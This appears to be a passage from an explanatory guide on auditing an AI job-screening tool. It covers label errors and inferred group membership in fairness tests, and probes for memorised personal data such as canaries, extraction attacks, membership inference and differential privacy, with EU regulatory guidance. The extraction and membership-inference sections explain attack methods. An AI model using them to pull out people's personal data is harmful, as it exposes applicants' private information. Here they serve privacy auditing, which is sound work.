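All the tests so far treat the labels as correct. In criminal justice, analysts often use an arrest as the label for an offence, although many offences lead to no arrest and police may arrest one group more readily than another. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how conclusions about a risk score change under different assumptions about label errors. On two real datasets, even small biases in the labels could cast doubt on those conclusions.

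The same kind of check works for the screening tool, which passed with 1,600 qualified people per group and an interval that ended at 7.2 points. If 40 percent of applicants are qualified, the recruiters also marked 2,400 people in Group B as unqualified. Suppose 16 of these were qualified and the tool rejected them all. Group B's false negative rate would rise to 20.8 percent, the interval would extend just beyond 8 points, and the pass would become "insufficient information". With 63 such mistakes, fewer than 3 for every 100 people marked unqualified, the measured difference itself would exceed 8 points. For any pass, an employer should calculate how many mistakes would change the result and ask whether its reviewers could have made that many.

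Labelling errors can distort the measured difference between groups even when they are equally common in both. Suppose the true false negative rates are 15 percent in Group A and 20 percent in Group B, but 10 percent of the people labelled qualified in each group are actually unqualified. Suppose also that the tool rejects 73 percent of unqualified people in Group A and 88 percent in Group B. The measured false negative rates would then be 20.8 and 26.8 percent. The difference would grow from 5 points to 6, making a false fail more likely.

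Wrong labels can also make a system look fairer as it becomes less fair. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted the labels of images in which models had to outline objects. In one dataset of faces, when they increased the corruption from 50 to 75 percent, the gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percent measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 percent measured against the correct ones. Judging applicants is a different task from outlining objects, but a hiring tool that learns from recruiters' past decisions could show the same effect if the same recruiters also label the test data.

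### Inferred group membership

Employers and insurers often don't know which group a person belongs to, and may infer it from names and addresses. Each inferred group then contains some members of the other. If a is the share of the inferred Group A who belong to Group B, and b is the share of the inferred Group B who belong to Group A, then

measured difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

provided that the mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions. With a and b both at 20 percent, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6. Testing more people makes this worse. If the true rates are 15 and 25 percent, a test with 4,000 qualified people in each inferred group would typically give an interval from about 4.5 to 7.5 points, and a tool that breaks the policy would pass.

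Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured this distortion using the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and address. Of the people they classified as Black, 74 percent were Black and 22 percent were white. They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex, and compared the gaps between Black and white voters.

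| How the researchers classified voters | Gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Inferred race, effect of mixing the groups only | $1.71 |
| Inferred race, full effect | $3.42 |

Mixing the groups reduced the gap by about a third, as the formula predicts. But the full comparison overstated the gap, because the classification mistakes were related to premiums. White people in mostly Black neighbourhoods were more likely to be classified as Black, and premiums there tended to be higher. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the measured gap shrank slightly. The design probably exaggerates the role of location, since premiums in these data depend only on postcode, age and sex. For a tool that reads job applications, the mistakes might instead be related to names, schools or languages, and the employer could not know in advance whether they would hide a difference or create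 one.

Asking people directly avoids the problem, though some will decline to answer. Xin and colleagues also mention trusted third parties that could hold the data on race and run the comparison without disclosing anyone's group to the company. If an employer has to infer group membership, it can ask a random sample of applicants to report their own group and estimate a and b from the answers. It should also check whether mistakes in the inferred groups are related to the tool's decisions. If they are not, it can divide both the measured difference and its margin of error by (1 − a − b). If a and b are both 20 percent, the margin grows by two-thirds, and the employer needs about 2.8 times as many people for the same precision.

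## How probes detect memorised training data

Suppose the provider trained the screening tool on past applications. Clause (b) requires that fewer than 0.1 percent of probes draw out applicants' personal data. Testers can choose among three main kinds of probe to check this, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Probe | What goes in | What testers compute | What counts as a hit |
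|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | An invented string that testers planted in the training data | Its rank among similar strings, by probability | A rank near the top |
| Extraction | The beginning of a training text | Whether, or how probably, the model produces the original ending | A matching ending |
| Membership inference | A complete record | How well the model predicts it, compared with models that never saw it | A score that very few unseen records reach |

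### Why models memorise

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. For common phrases, most of this increase comes from learning general patterns of the language. No pattern predicts an applicant's phone number, so the model can make it more probable only by storing something about that number.

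A model can memorise a string that appears only once in its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model on the result. The model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text, and the researchers stopped training before it began to overfit. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, it still completed the number. In their experiments, models memorised rare strings well before reaching their best performance, so stopping training earlier does not reliably prevent memorisation.

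Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) planted secrets in the training data of Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, a secret's presence in the data raised the model's score for it by 0.007 with one copy, 0.178 with four and 0.552 with eight.

Larger models also memorise more. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested Pythia models on 500 documents from their shared training data, each containing a real email address or phone number. Maricato counted a leak if a model reproduced the address or number when given the text that preceded it, but not when given unrelated text. The smallest model leaked 5.6 percent of the addresses and numbers, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, leaked 16.6 percent.

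### Canaries and exposure

A canary is an invented string that testers add to the training data, such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, they calculate the probability that the model gives to this sentence and to the same sentence with other nine-digit numbers, and rank them all. The exposure of the canary is

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

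The provider of the screening tool could plant an invented application with a random four-digit staff code. There are 10,000 possible codes, which gives the following values.

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

Each extra point halves the number of guesses needed to reach the right code when guessing in the model's order of probability. A code that the model has not memorised is equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure would be 1 or more half the time and about 1.4 on average. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, nevertheless interprets an exposure of 0 as no memorisation. An exposure of 10 or more would occur by chance about once in 1,000 cases, so it is good evidence of memorisation even from a single canary. To detect weaker memorisation,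 testers need to plant many canaries and compare their average exposure with 1.4.

Exposure values are comparable only between canaries of the same format. A value of 13 is almost the maximum for a four-digit code, but for a nine-digit number it means a rank of about 120,000. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the planted nine-digit number ranked first, with an exposure of about 30. The model gave it roughly 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit.

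Carlini and colleagues developed the method for text completion and used it to test Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Researchers now also use canaries to test fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) checks whether a fine-tuned model writes out a planted code and ranks that code against alternatives. The ranking can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never writes out the code.

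Canaries have to be in the data before training starts, so an employer that buys a finished tool cannot use them. They also measure memorisation only for strings of a certain kind. A real applicant's address may be easier to memorise than a random code, for instance because it appears in several applications.

### One completion or many attempts

In an extraction test, testers split a passage of training text into a beginning and an ending, often of 50 tokens each, then give the model the beginning and check whether it produces the ending. In the usual version, the model always picks the most probable next token, so each passage gets a yes-or-no result that is the same every time.

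Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that this version misses passages that users could easily obtain. In one example, the correct token was the model's top choice for the first 36 tokens of the ending and its second choice for the 37th. At that point, the deterministic completion diverged from the original text and never returned to it. Many deployed systems instead choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. With a common form of this sampling, the model produced the exact ending in 16.2 percent of attempts.

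If q is the probability of producing the ending in one attempt, then

probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability p is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For q = 0.162, a user would need about 6 attempts on average to succeed, and 17 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Testers can calculate q without making these attempts by multiplying the probabilities of the ending's tokens, each given the correct text before it. This takes a single pass through the model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the formula to models that do not generate text strictly from left to right.

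The result for clause (b) depends on the number of attempts. Suppose testers probe 1,000 past applications, and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing personal data from the application. With one attempt per application, they can expect one hit. With 100 attempts per application, they can expect 100 hits, which is still 0.1 percent of attempts, but about 95 of the 1,000 applications will have leaked at least once. The criterion should therefore fix the number of attempts per application and count the applications that leak at least once.

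Hayes and colleagues recommend no values for n and p because the acceptable risk depends on the information, and leaking a phone number is worse than leaking a stock phrase. They suggest choosing n based on how many queries an attacker could make, which a provider can also restrict by limiting each user's query rate.

### Membership inference

A membership probe tests whether a text was in the training data without requiring the model to reproduce it. The simplest version calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, and flags the text as training data if the loss is low. This works poorly because some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. A standard covering letter may have a lower loss than an unusual one, even if only the unusual one was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that using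 a separate threshold for each record greatly improves the results.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) sets such thresholds by training other models for comparison. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced it. Testers train many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and calculate each model's loss on that record. They fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw the record and another to the losses of those that did not. They then look up the tested model's loss on both curves:

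likelihood ratio = height of the "with" curve / height of the "without" curve

Suppose models trained without an application have an average loss of 3.0 on it, models trained with it average 2.6, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the tested model's loss is 2.5, the ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence that the application was in its training data. If both groups of models instead averaged 2.5, as they might on a standard letter, the same loss would give a ratio of 1, which is no evidence.

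Average accuracy is a misleading score for these probes. A false positive is an unseen record that the probe flags as training data. The table compares two imaginary probes on 1,000 training records and 1,000 unseen ones.

| | Probe X | Probe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Training records flagged (true positive rate) | 600 (60%) | 20 (2%) |
| Unseen records flagged (false positive rate) | 400 (40%) | 1 (0.1%) |
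| Accuracy | 60% | 51% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 95% |

Probe Y is barely more accurate than random guessing, yet it identifies 20 people almost with certainty, whereas Probe X establishes little about anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent or less. Most earlier probes performed poorly by this standard, and LiRA was ten times as powerful.

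A low false positive rate does not guarantee reliable flags. If only 100 of 10,000 candidate records were in the training data, Probe Y would flag 2 of them along with about 10 unseen records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar effect in practice. With realistic proportions of training records and models that were not overfitted, the share of correct flags fell from nearly perfect to much lower. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk and advises against relying on the few records that a single run flags.

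LiRA is also expensive, since training even one large language model from scratch costs more than most researchers can afford. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports training reference models on an unusually large scale and finds that such attacks can succeed on pre-trained language models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) proposes estimating LiRA's success from the tested model's losses alone. A provider that has only fine-tuned an existing model can repeat the fine-tuning many times at a much lower cost.

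*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for testers who can see only a system's text output. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document, samples several continuations and measures how much they overlap with the actual text. On WikiMIA, a benchmark of older and newer Wikipedia texts, the method reached an AUC of up to 0.64 for versions of GPT-3.5. The AUC is the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen text, so 0.5 is chance.

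Maricato obtained an AUC of 0.97 on WikiMIA texts with a classifier that used only their words and did not query a language model. The benchmark's older and newer texts cover different events, so a probe can tell them apart without detecting any memorisation. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles.

### Comparison with matched text the model never saw

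Extraction tests also need a fair comparison with unseen text, because a capable model can complete some passages it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme case. A version of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, was asked to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded for 70.1 percent of passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of passages written after its training data ended, so the high rate on training passages does not show large-scale memorisation.

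Testers run the same procedure on the suspected training passages and on controls, which are passages that the model cannot have seen but that resemble the suspected ones in source, format and length. They claim that the model memorised a passage only if it gives that passage a higher probability than it gives to almost all the controls. For the screening tool, the controls could be applications for the same posts, submitted after training.

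The comparison gives each suspected passage a conformal p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (number of controls + 1)

where the score is the probability of producing the passage's ending. If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The reasoning does not depend on how the scores are distributed. If the passage were also unseen and came from the same source as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it would be among the top five in only 0.5 percent of cases.

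Testers can choose the false positive rate in advance and convert it into a calibrated threshold. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1 percent, they calculate 0.001 × 5,001 and round down to 5, so a passage must score above the fifth-highest control. A rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 controls, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 0.001.

Cooper and colleagues applied this to 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and tested endings of 10 and 50 tokens.

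| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Seen endings that the deterministic completion matched | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False positive rate, from unseen endings | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Calibrated threshold at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Seen endings above the threshold, less the false positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The model reproduced unseen 10-token endings about 24 percent as often as seen ones. A test on training text alone would have attributed the whole 7.54 percent reproduction rate to memorisation. Short endings are often predictable, so the model has to be almost certain of an ending before its prediction counts as evidence of memorisation. With 50-token endings, a probability of about one in 100,000 is enough, and the test finds more memorisation even though the model completes fewer passages.

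The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a chosen false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the actual rate would be between 0.03 and 0.2 percent for 95 percent of such sets. The guarantee also applies to one passage at a time, so a test of 5,000 unseen passages would still produce about five false claims, and testers would need to correct for multiple tests.

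If some of the controls were in the training data after all, they raise the threshold and hide memorisation. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls overlapped with training text. Removing them raised the measured memorisation from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest threshold for 50-token endings. The screening tool could have the same problem if people applied again with the same CV. If the controls are harder to predict than the suspected passages, the threshold is too low and testers will claim memorisation too often.

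A score below the threshold is not evidence against memorisation, because the model may have stored the passage in a form that a different prompt prefix or decoding method would elicit. Such a score is therefore closer to "insufficient information" than to a pass.

### Memorised text that nobody could extract

Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each of four books from its training data with a book that the same author published after the training data ended. From the newer books, they removed quotations from older works, which the model had probably seen. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token ending in the newer book.

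The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even the lowest is well above chance, because it corresponds to an average probability of about 29 percent for each of the 50 tokens. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

Each threshold comes from a single control book, so it has no guaranteed false positive rate, and another book by the same author might have given a higher threshold. The main result does not depend on the exact value, since passages above a threshold 100,000 times as high still covered 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*.

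No user could realistically extract most of this text. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of extracting it. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to extract passages covering 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that clears the calibrated threshold and that the model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts.

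A policy should specify whether it limits what the tool memorises or what probes can extract. Clause (b) limits what probes extract, so the tool could comply even if it had memorised many applications. A promise that the tool retains no applicant's data would be much harder to keep, and these tests could only disprove it.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

Probes look for memorisation after training, whereas differential privacy limits it in advance. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record hardly changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. For two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible models,

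probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without the record

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the influence of a single record. At ε = 0, the record has no influence at all. At ε = 1, it can change any probability by a factor of at most 2.7, at ε = 5 by 148, and at ε = 8 by almost 3,000. In practice, developers usually allow a small additional probability, δ, by which the limit may be exceeded. The standard method, DP-SGD, restricts how far each training example can move the parameters at each step (clipping) and then adds random noise.

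Che and colleagues worked out what this implies for extraction. Let κ be the probability that someone could guess a secret without any help from the record, using the same number of guesses. If δ = 0, then

probability of extraction ≤ the smaller of e^ε × κ and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − κ)

| Chance of guessing the secret anyway | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 5 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 99.4% | 99.97% |
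| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 1 in 1 billion | Below 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.0003% |

At ε = 5, the guarantee protects a random nine-digit number very well and a four-digit code fairly well. It does almost nothing for a fact with ten likely values, such as which of ten departments an applicant worked in. But someone could often guess such a fact without the tool.

Testers should choose canaries that are hard enough to guess, because a successful extraction is otherwise not evidence against a claimed ε. In a simulation at ε = 1 with four guesses allowed, Che and colleagues extracted an easily guessed canary 41 percent of the time without any breach of the guarantee. Four guesses without the model's help would have succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. Under the same conditions, they extracted a canary with about 1,000 equally likely values only 1 percent of the time.

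The guarantee covers one record, and it weakens quickly when the same information appears in several. For k copies, a simple and cautious rule is to replace ε with k × ε. If a person applied ten times and the provider trained with ε = 1 per application, the limit for ε = 10 applies to a phone number that appears in all ten. A provider can avoid this by treating all of a person's applications as one record, which usually requires more noise.

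Epsilon also limits membership inference, but only loosely at the values that developers often use. The largest possible gap between a probe's true and false positive rates is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 46 percentage points at ε = 1 and almost 99 at ε = 5. Actual models can leak far less than these worst cases allow. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m with values of ε from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each canary, and found no measurable memorisation or successful extraction. An employer should ask its provider for ε, for what counts as one record, and for the results of probes, because it cannot work out any of these from the other two.

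### When probes disagree

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how often a value must appear before a model leaks it. They took 800 email addresses and phone numbers from a dataset of personal information and planted each one 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the fine-tuning data. For comparison, they used another 1,000 values that were absent from the training data. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters in three ways: without protection, with clipping only, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5. They ran each combination three times.

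In the extraction test, the model received the text that preceded a value in training. A hit meant that the value appeared anywhere in the model's deterministic answer. The table gives the average share of values extracted.

| Model | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies | 50 copies, clipping only | 50 copies, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
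| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% |

Each level of repetition used different values, so the researchers also tested the same 50 values at several levels on Gemma-2-2B. Extraction rose from 0 percent with one copy to 90 percent with ten and 98 percent with fifty, which confirms that repetition was the cause. Clipping alone delayed extraction in some models. For LLaMA, it cut the rate at ten copies from 64.4 to 2.2 percent but did not prevent extraction at fifty. VaultGemma's original training used differential privacy, but this did not protect data introduced later.

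Much of the difference between the models in the table comes from the training settings. In a further experiment, Noor and colleagues chose the settings that gave each model its best results on ordinary tasks. When the models were trained without protection, the share of values extracted among those that appeared ten times in the training data rose from 1.1 to 93.6 percent for Gemma-3 and from 0 to 95.8 percent for VaultGemma. For Gemma-3, they also extracted about 30 percent of the values that appeared only once, although this rate varied widely between runs. A provider therefore cannot rely on a leakage result from another company's use of the same base model.

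With DP-SGD, the researchers extracted nothing in 9,600 deterministic tests or in ten random attempts per value. This is better than the formal guarantee, which covers only single training examples. For a value with 50 copies, the cautious rule gives ε = 250, which is effectively no limit. The result therefore shows only how these models behaved under these attacks. Larger models might behave differently, and more attempts might extract something.

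The protection also made the models less capable. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 percent and VaultGemma's fell from 54 to 32 percent, which is about chance for three possible answers. A model that has learned little will also leak little, which may partly explain why the protected models leaked nothing. But Gemma-2 with its best settings also leaked nothing and still reached 79 percent, compared with 87 percent without protection, so reduced learning is not the whole explanation.

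The researchers then asked whether memorisation scores could identify the planted values a model would reveal. They combined the results for all four models without protection and with clipping, where they had extracted 3,613 of 19,200 values. The AUC measures how well a score separates the extracted values from the others.

| Score | AUC for predicting extraction |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69 |
| Exposure | 0.69 |
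| Window-Based Comparison, a recent membership probe | 0.54 |

On Gemma-2-2B without protection, the membership probe distinguished planted values from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.74, but it was no better than chance at predicting which planted values could be extracted (AUC 0.47). A likely reason is that a deterministic completion fails at the first wrong token, while a membership score can combine evidence from many tokens. The probe can therefore detect that a phone number was in the training data even if the model gets one digit wrong when completing it.

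*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* found no correlation between how well membership inference works and how well extraction works. Maricato used a benchmark whose seen and unseen texts came from the same source. Sampling from the models added no significant information about membership beyond what the words alone revealed, but it did extract real email addresses and phone numbers. Che and colleagues prove that neither kind of measure limits the other, and show that someone who controls training or deployment can make a secret retrievable without loss-based tests detecting it.

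For clause (b), extraction is the most direct test, because the clause limits what the tool reveals. Loss and exposure can help testers decide which applications to probe most intensively, but a low score should not exempt any application from the test. Membership inference matters if being in the training data is itself sensitive. For example, a probe that reveals only that someone applied could harm an applicant who has not told their current employer about their job search.

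## When a model passes a test for personal-data leakage

Clause (b) of the employer's policy requires that fewer than 0.1 percent of probes extract past applicants' personal data. A correct phone number in an output may not have come from the training data, and a test that finds no leaks may have missed some. The employer therefore has to define what counts as a leak and how many probes without a leak are enough.

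### Four ways to produce personal data

If a tester asks the screening tool about a past applicant and the answer contains an email address or a phone number, four events could explain why it appeared.

| Event | Example | How testers can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The tool gives a phone number from a training application | It succeeds more often for people in the training data than for unseen people |
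| Inference | The tool builds an email address from the applicant's name | It is right about as often for unseen people |
| Invention | The tool makes up a plausible number | The number matches no record, or matches one by chance |
| Copying | The tool repeats a number from a CV in the prompt | The number changes when testers change the CV |

A model may output personal data by repeating its training data, copying from the prompt, inferring details or inventing them. Only repetition is evidence of memorisation, but the other three can also do harm. An inferred address may be correct, and an invented phone number may belong to a stranger. Copying is harmless if a recruiter has just uploaded the CV, but not if the software has put another applicant's file into the prompt. Testers should count the four events separately because they need different remedies. For example, training with differential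 privacy would reduce repetition but would not stop the software from putting the wrong file into the prompt.

### Hints in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much apparent leakage comes from hints in the prompt. They tested three multilingual models, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. The models' training data are public, so the researchers could search them for real names, email addresses and phone numbers.

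For each address or number, they calculated its overlap with the prompt:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared with the prompt / length of the address or number

If a prompt contains a fax number that shares nine consecutive digits with a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.9. In the first test, the model received the 100 tokens that preceded the address or number in training. The largest model produced these results.

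| | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct completions | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| Average overlap when correct | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average overlap otherwise | 0.50 | 0.18 |

When the researchers counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two.

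In the second test, the prompt gave a person's name, sometimes with another detail, and asked for a missing detail. The largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, of which 143 were Gmail addresses that closely followed the person's name. It also produced 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian, and in every case the email address in the prompt already contained the digits. Strong hints also let the models complete the details of people who were not in the training data. Most of the correct answers therefore came from inference or from copying the prompt.

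The third test used general requests for lists of addresses or numbers, with no hint about any person. From 20,000 outputs per language and type of data, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. Luo and colleagues consider this negligible because they made up less than 0.3 percent of what the model generated and included generic addresses beginning with "info@". But an evaluator applying a policy that allows no leaks could not dismiss the phone numbers. Some may have matched by chance, so the count does not show how many the model had memorised.

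Counting only cases with low overlap removes false evidence of memorisation, but it can also remove real cases. A model may have memorised an address that resembles its owner's name, and it discloses the address whether or not it memorised it. The multilingual study also covers only models with their original, general training. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned models on personal details, two of the models revealed every value that appeared 50 times. The low rates in the multilingual study therefore give little assurance to an employer whose tool was trained on job applications. The employer's testers can still use the method by reporting the overlap for each hit and repeating the probes for people who applied after training.

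### Leaks that nobody tried to cause

Extraction tests deliberately prompt a model to reproduce its training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared these tests with inputs that contain no training text. They used three base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They generated 200,000 outputs and searched the full training data for matches to each one.

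The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The ranges cover four combinations of model and training data.

| Input | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| No prompt | 1.9% to 41.4% |
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| An unseen sentence close to the training topics | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |

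Ordinary sentences drew out far less training text than the extraction test did. Without a prompt, however, one model, OLMo 3 32B, reproduced long passages in 41.4 percent of outputs, compared with 9.0 percent in the extraction test. The researchers express such comparisons as a propensity score:

propensity = rate without an attack / (rate without an attack + rate under attack)

For OLMo this ratio is 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. Any value above 0.5 means that the attack reproduced less training text than ordinary generation did. Most of the text reproduced without a prompt was duplicated material such as software licences and code. But another model, Comma, also reproduced passages that occur only once in its training data, in 6.6 percent of outputs without a prompt and 5.1 percent under attack.

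These figures describe training text in general. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so the study does not measure how often the models output personal data. Barmina and colleagues state that their method is not a compliance tool. They also did not test instruction-trained models, which may behave differently.

Three of the findings still matter for testing the screening tool. The first is that, under attack, the models produced the actual continuation of the document in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs, so most long matches came from other documents. Testers should therefore search every output for the details of all past applicants, because checking only for those of the applicant named in the probe could miss someone else's.

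Repetition also raises the chance of a long match in ordinary use. Among the sentences close to the training topics, 10.7 to 16.2 percent produced a long match at least once in ten attempts, several times the rate for a single attempt. Further training on other material did little to reduce long matches, so a provider should not assume that updating a tool erases old applications. When a separate project, Danish Foundation Models, trained Comma further on a mixture of mostly Danish text, the share of outputs under attack with long matches to Comma's original data fell only from 13.6 to 11.4 percent.

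### The European legal test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. If a provider could show that its model is anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model itself. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out what the provider would have to show. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, adopted the opinion at the request of the Irish authority.

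A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining the data of any person in the training set is "insignificant". This applies both to extracting data directly from the model, for instance from its parameters, and to obtaining them through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment covers all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and other information that would help to identify someone. A public model may need tougher tests than one that only a few employees can use.

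The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", and a limit of 0.1 percent of probes can't stand in for one. Suppose testers probe 10,000 past applications, and one applicant's phone number comes out on every attempt while nothing else leaks. The measured rate is 0.01 percent, well within the limit in clause (b), but that applicant's number is almost certain to leak.

The legal test also covers more than clause (b). The EDPB includes membership inference among the risks and notes that data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred them. A false statement about a real applicant could therefore matter legally even if no training document contained it.

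A model that fails the test can still be legal, but anyone who handles it must comply with the GDPR, which includes having a legal basis and respecting people's rights over their data. An employer that buys such a model should also check whether the provider obtained and used the training data lawfully.

### The French regulator's method

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), published by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, sets out a procedure for applying the opinion. The CNIL expects every provider that trains a model on personal data to carry out and document an analysis. The first step is to look for indicators that the model may have memorised personal data.

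| Area | Indicators | In the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Identifying details, rare cases, duplicates | Names and addresses, unusual careers, people who applied several times |
| Training method | Many parameters for the amount of data, overfitting, no differential privacy, fine-tuning on personal data | Depends on the provider's choices, but the tool learned from applications |
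| Function | Output that resembles the training data | Written explanations about applicants |
| Published research | Successful attacks on similar models | Extraction from fine-tuned language models |

A single indicator can be enough to require attack tests, but having none does not prove that a model won't leak personal data. Even a model that produces only scores may need testing. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model predicts the risk of lung cancer from location, medical history and habits. Few patients come from some areas, so an attacker might use the model's scores to find out whether a patient from one of those areas has the disease.

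The tests can include membership inference, attempts to make the model reproduce training data, and several other attacks that try to recover or reconstruct data. A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another, even one of the same type. The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. If one succeeds, the provider can stop and assume that all types of data in the training set are equally exposed, or continue testing to measure how likely each type is to be exposed.

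The CNIL illustrates this choice with a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public texts used in the original training, but none from the reports. The hospital can assume the reports are equally easy to extract and protect the model accordingly, or it can test the model with harder attacks to find out how exposed they are. Unless it makes that assumption, it has to try the harder attacks that someone might reasonably use, even though the simple queries extracted nothing from the reports.

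The documentation should cover the attackers the provider considered, the protective measures it took, the remaining risks and, in most cases, the results of attack tests. The EDPB also wants it to state who tested the model, when and how. If an authority cannot confirm from the evidence that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the provider has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

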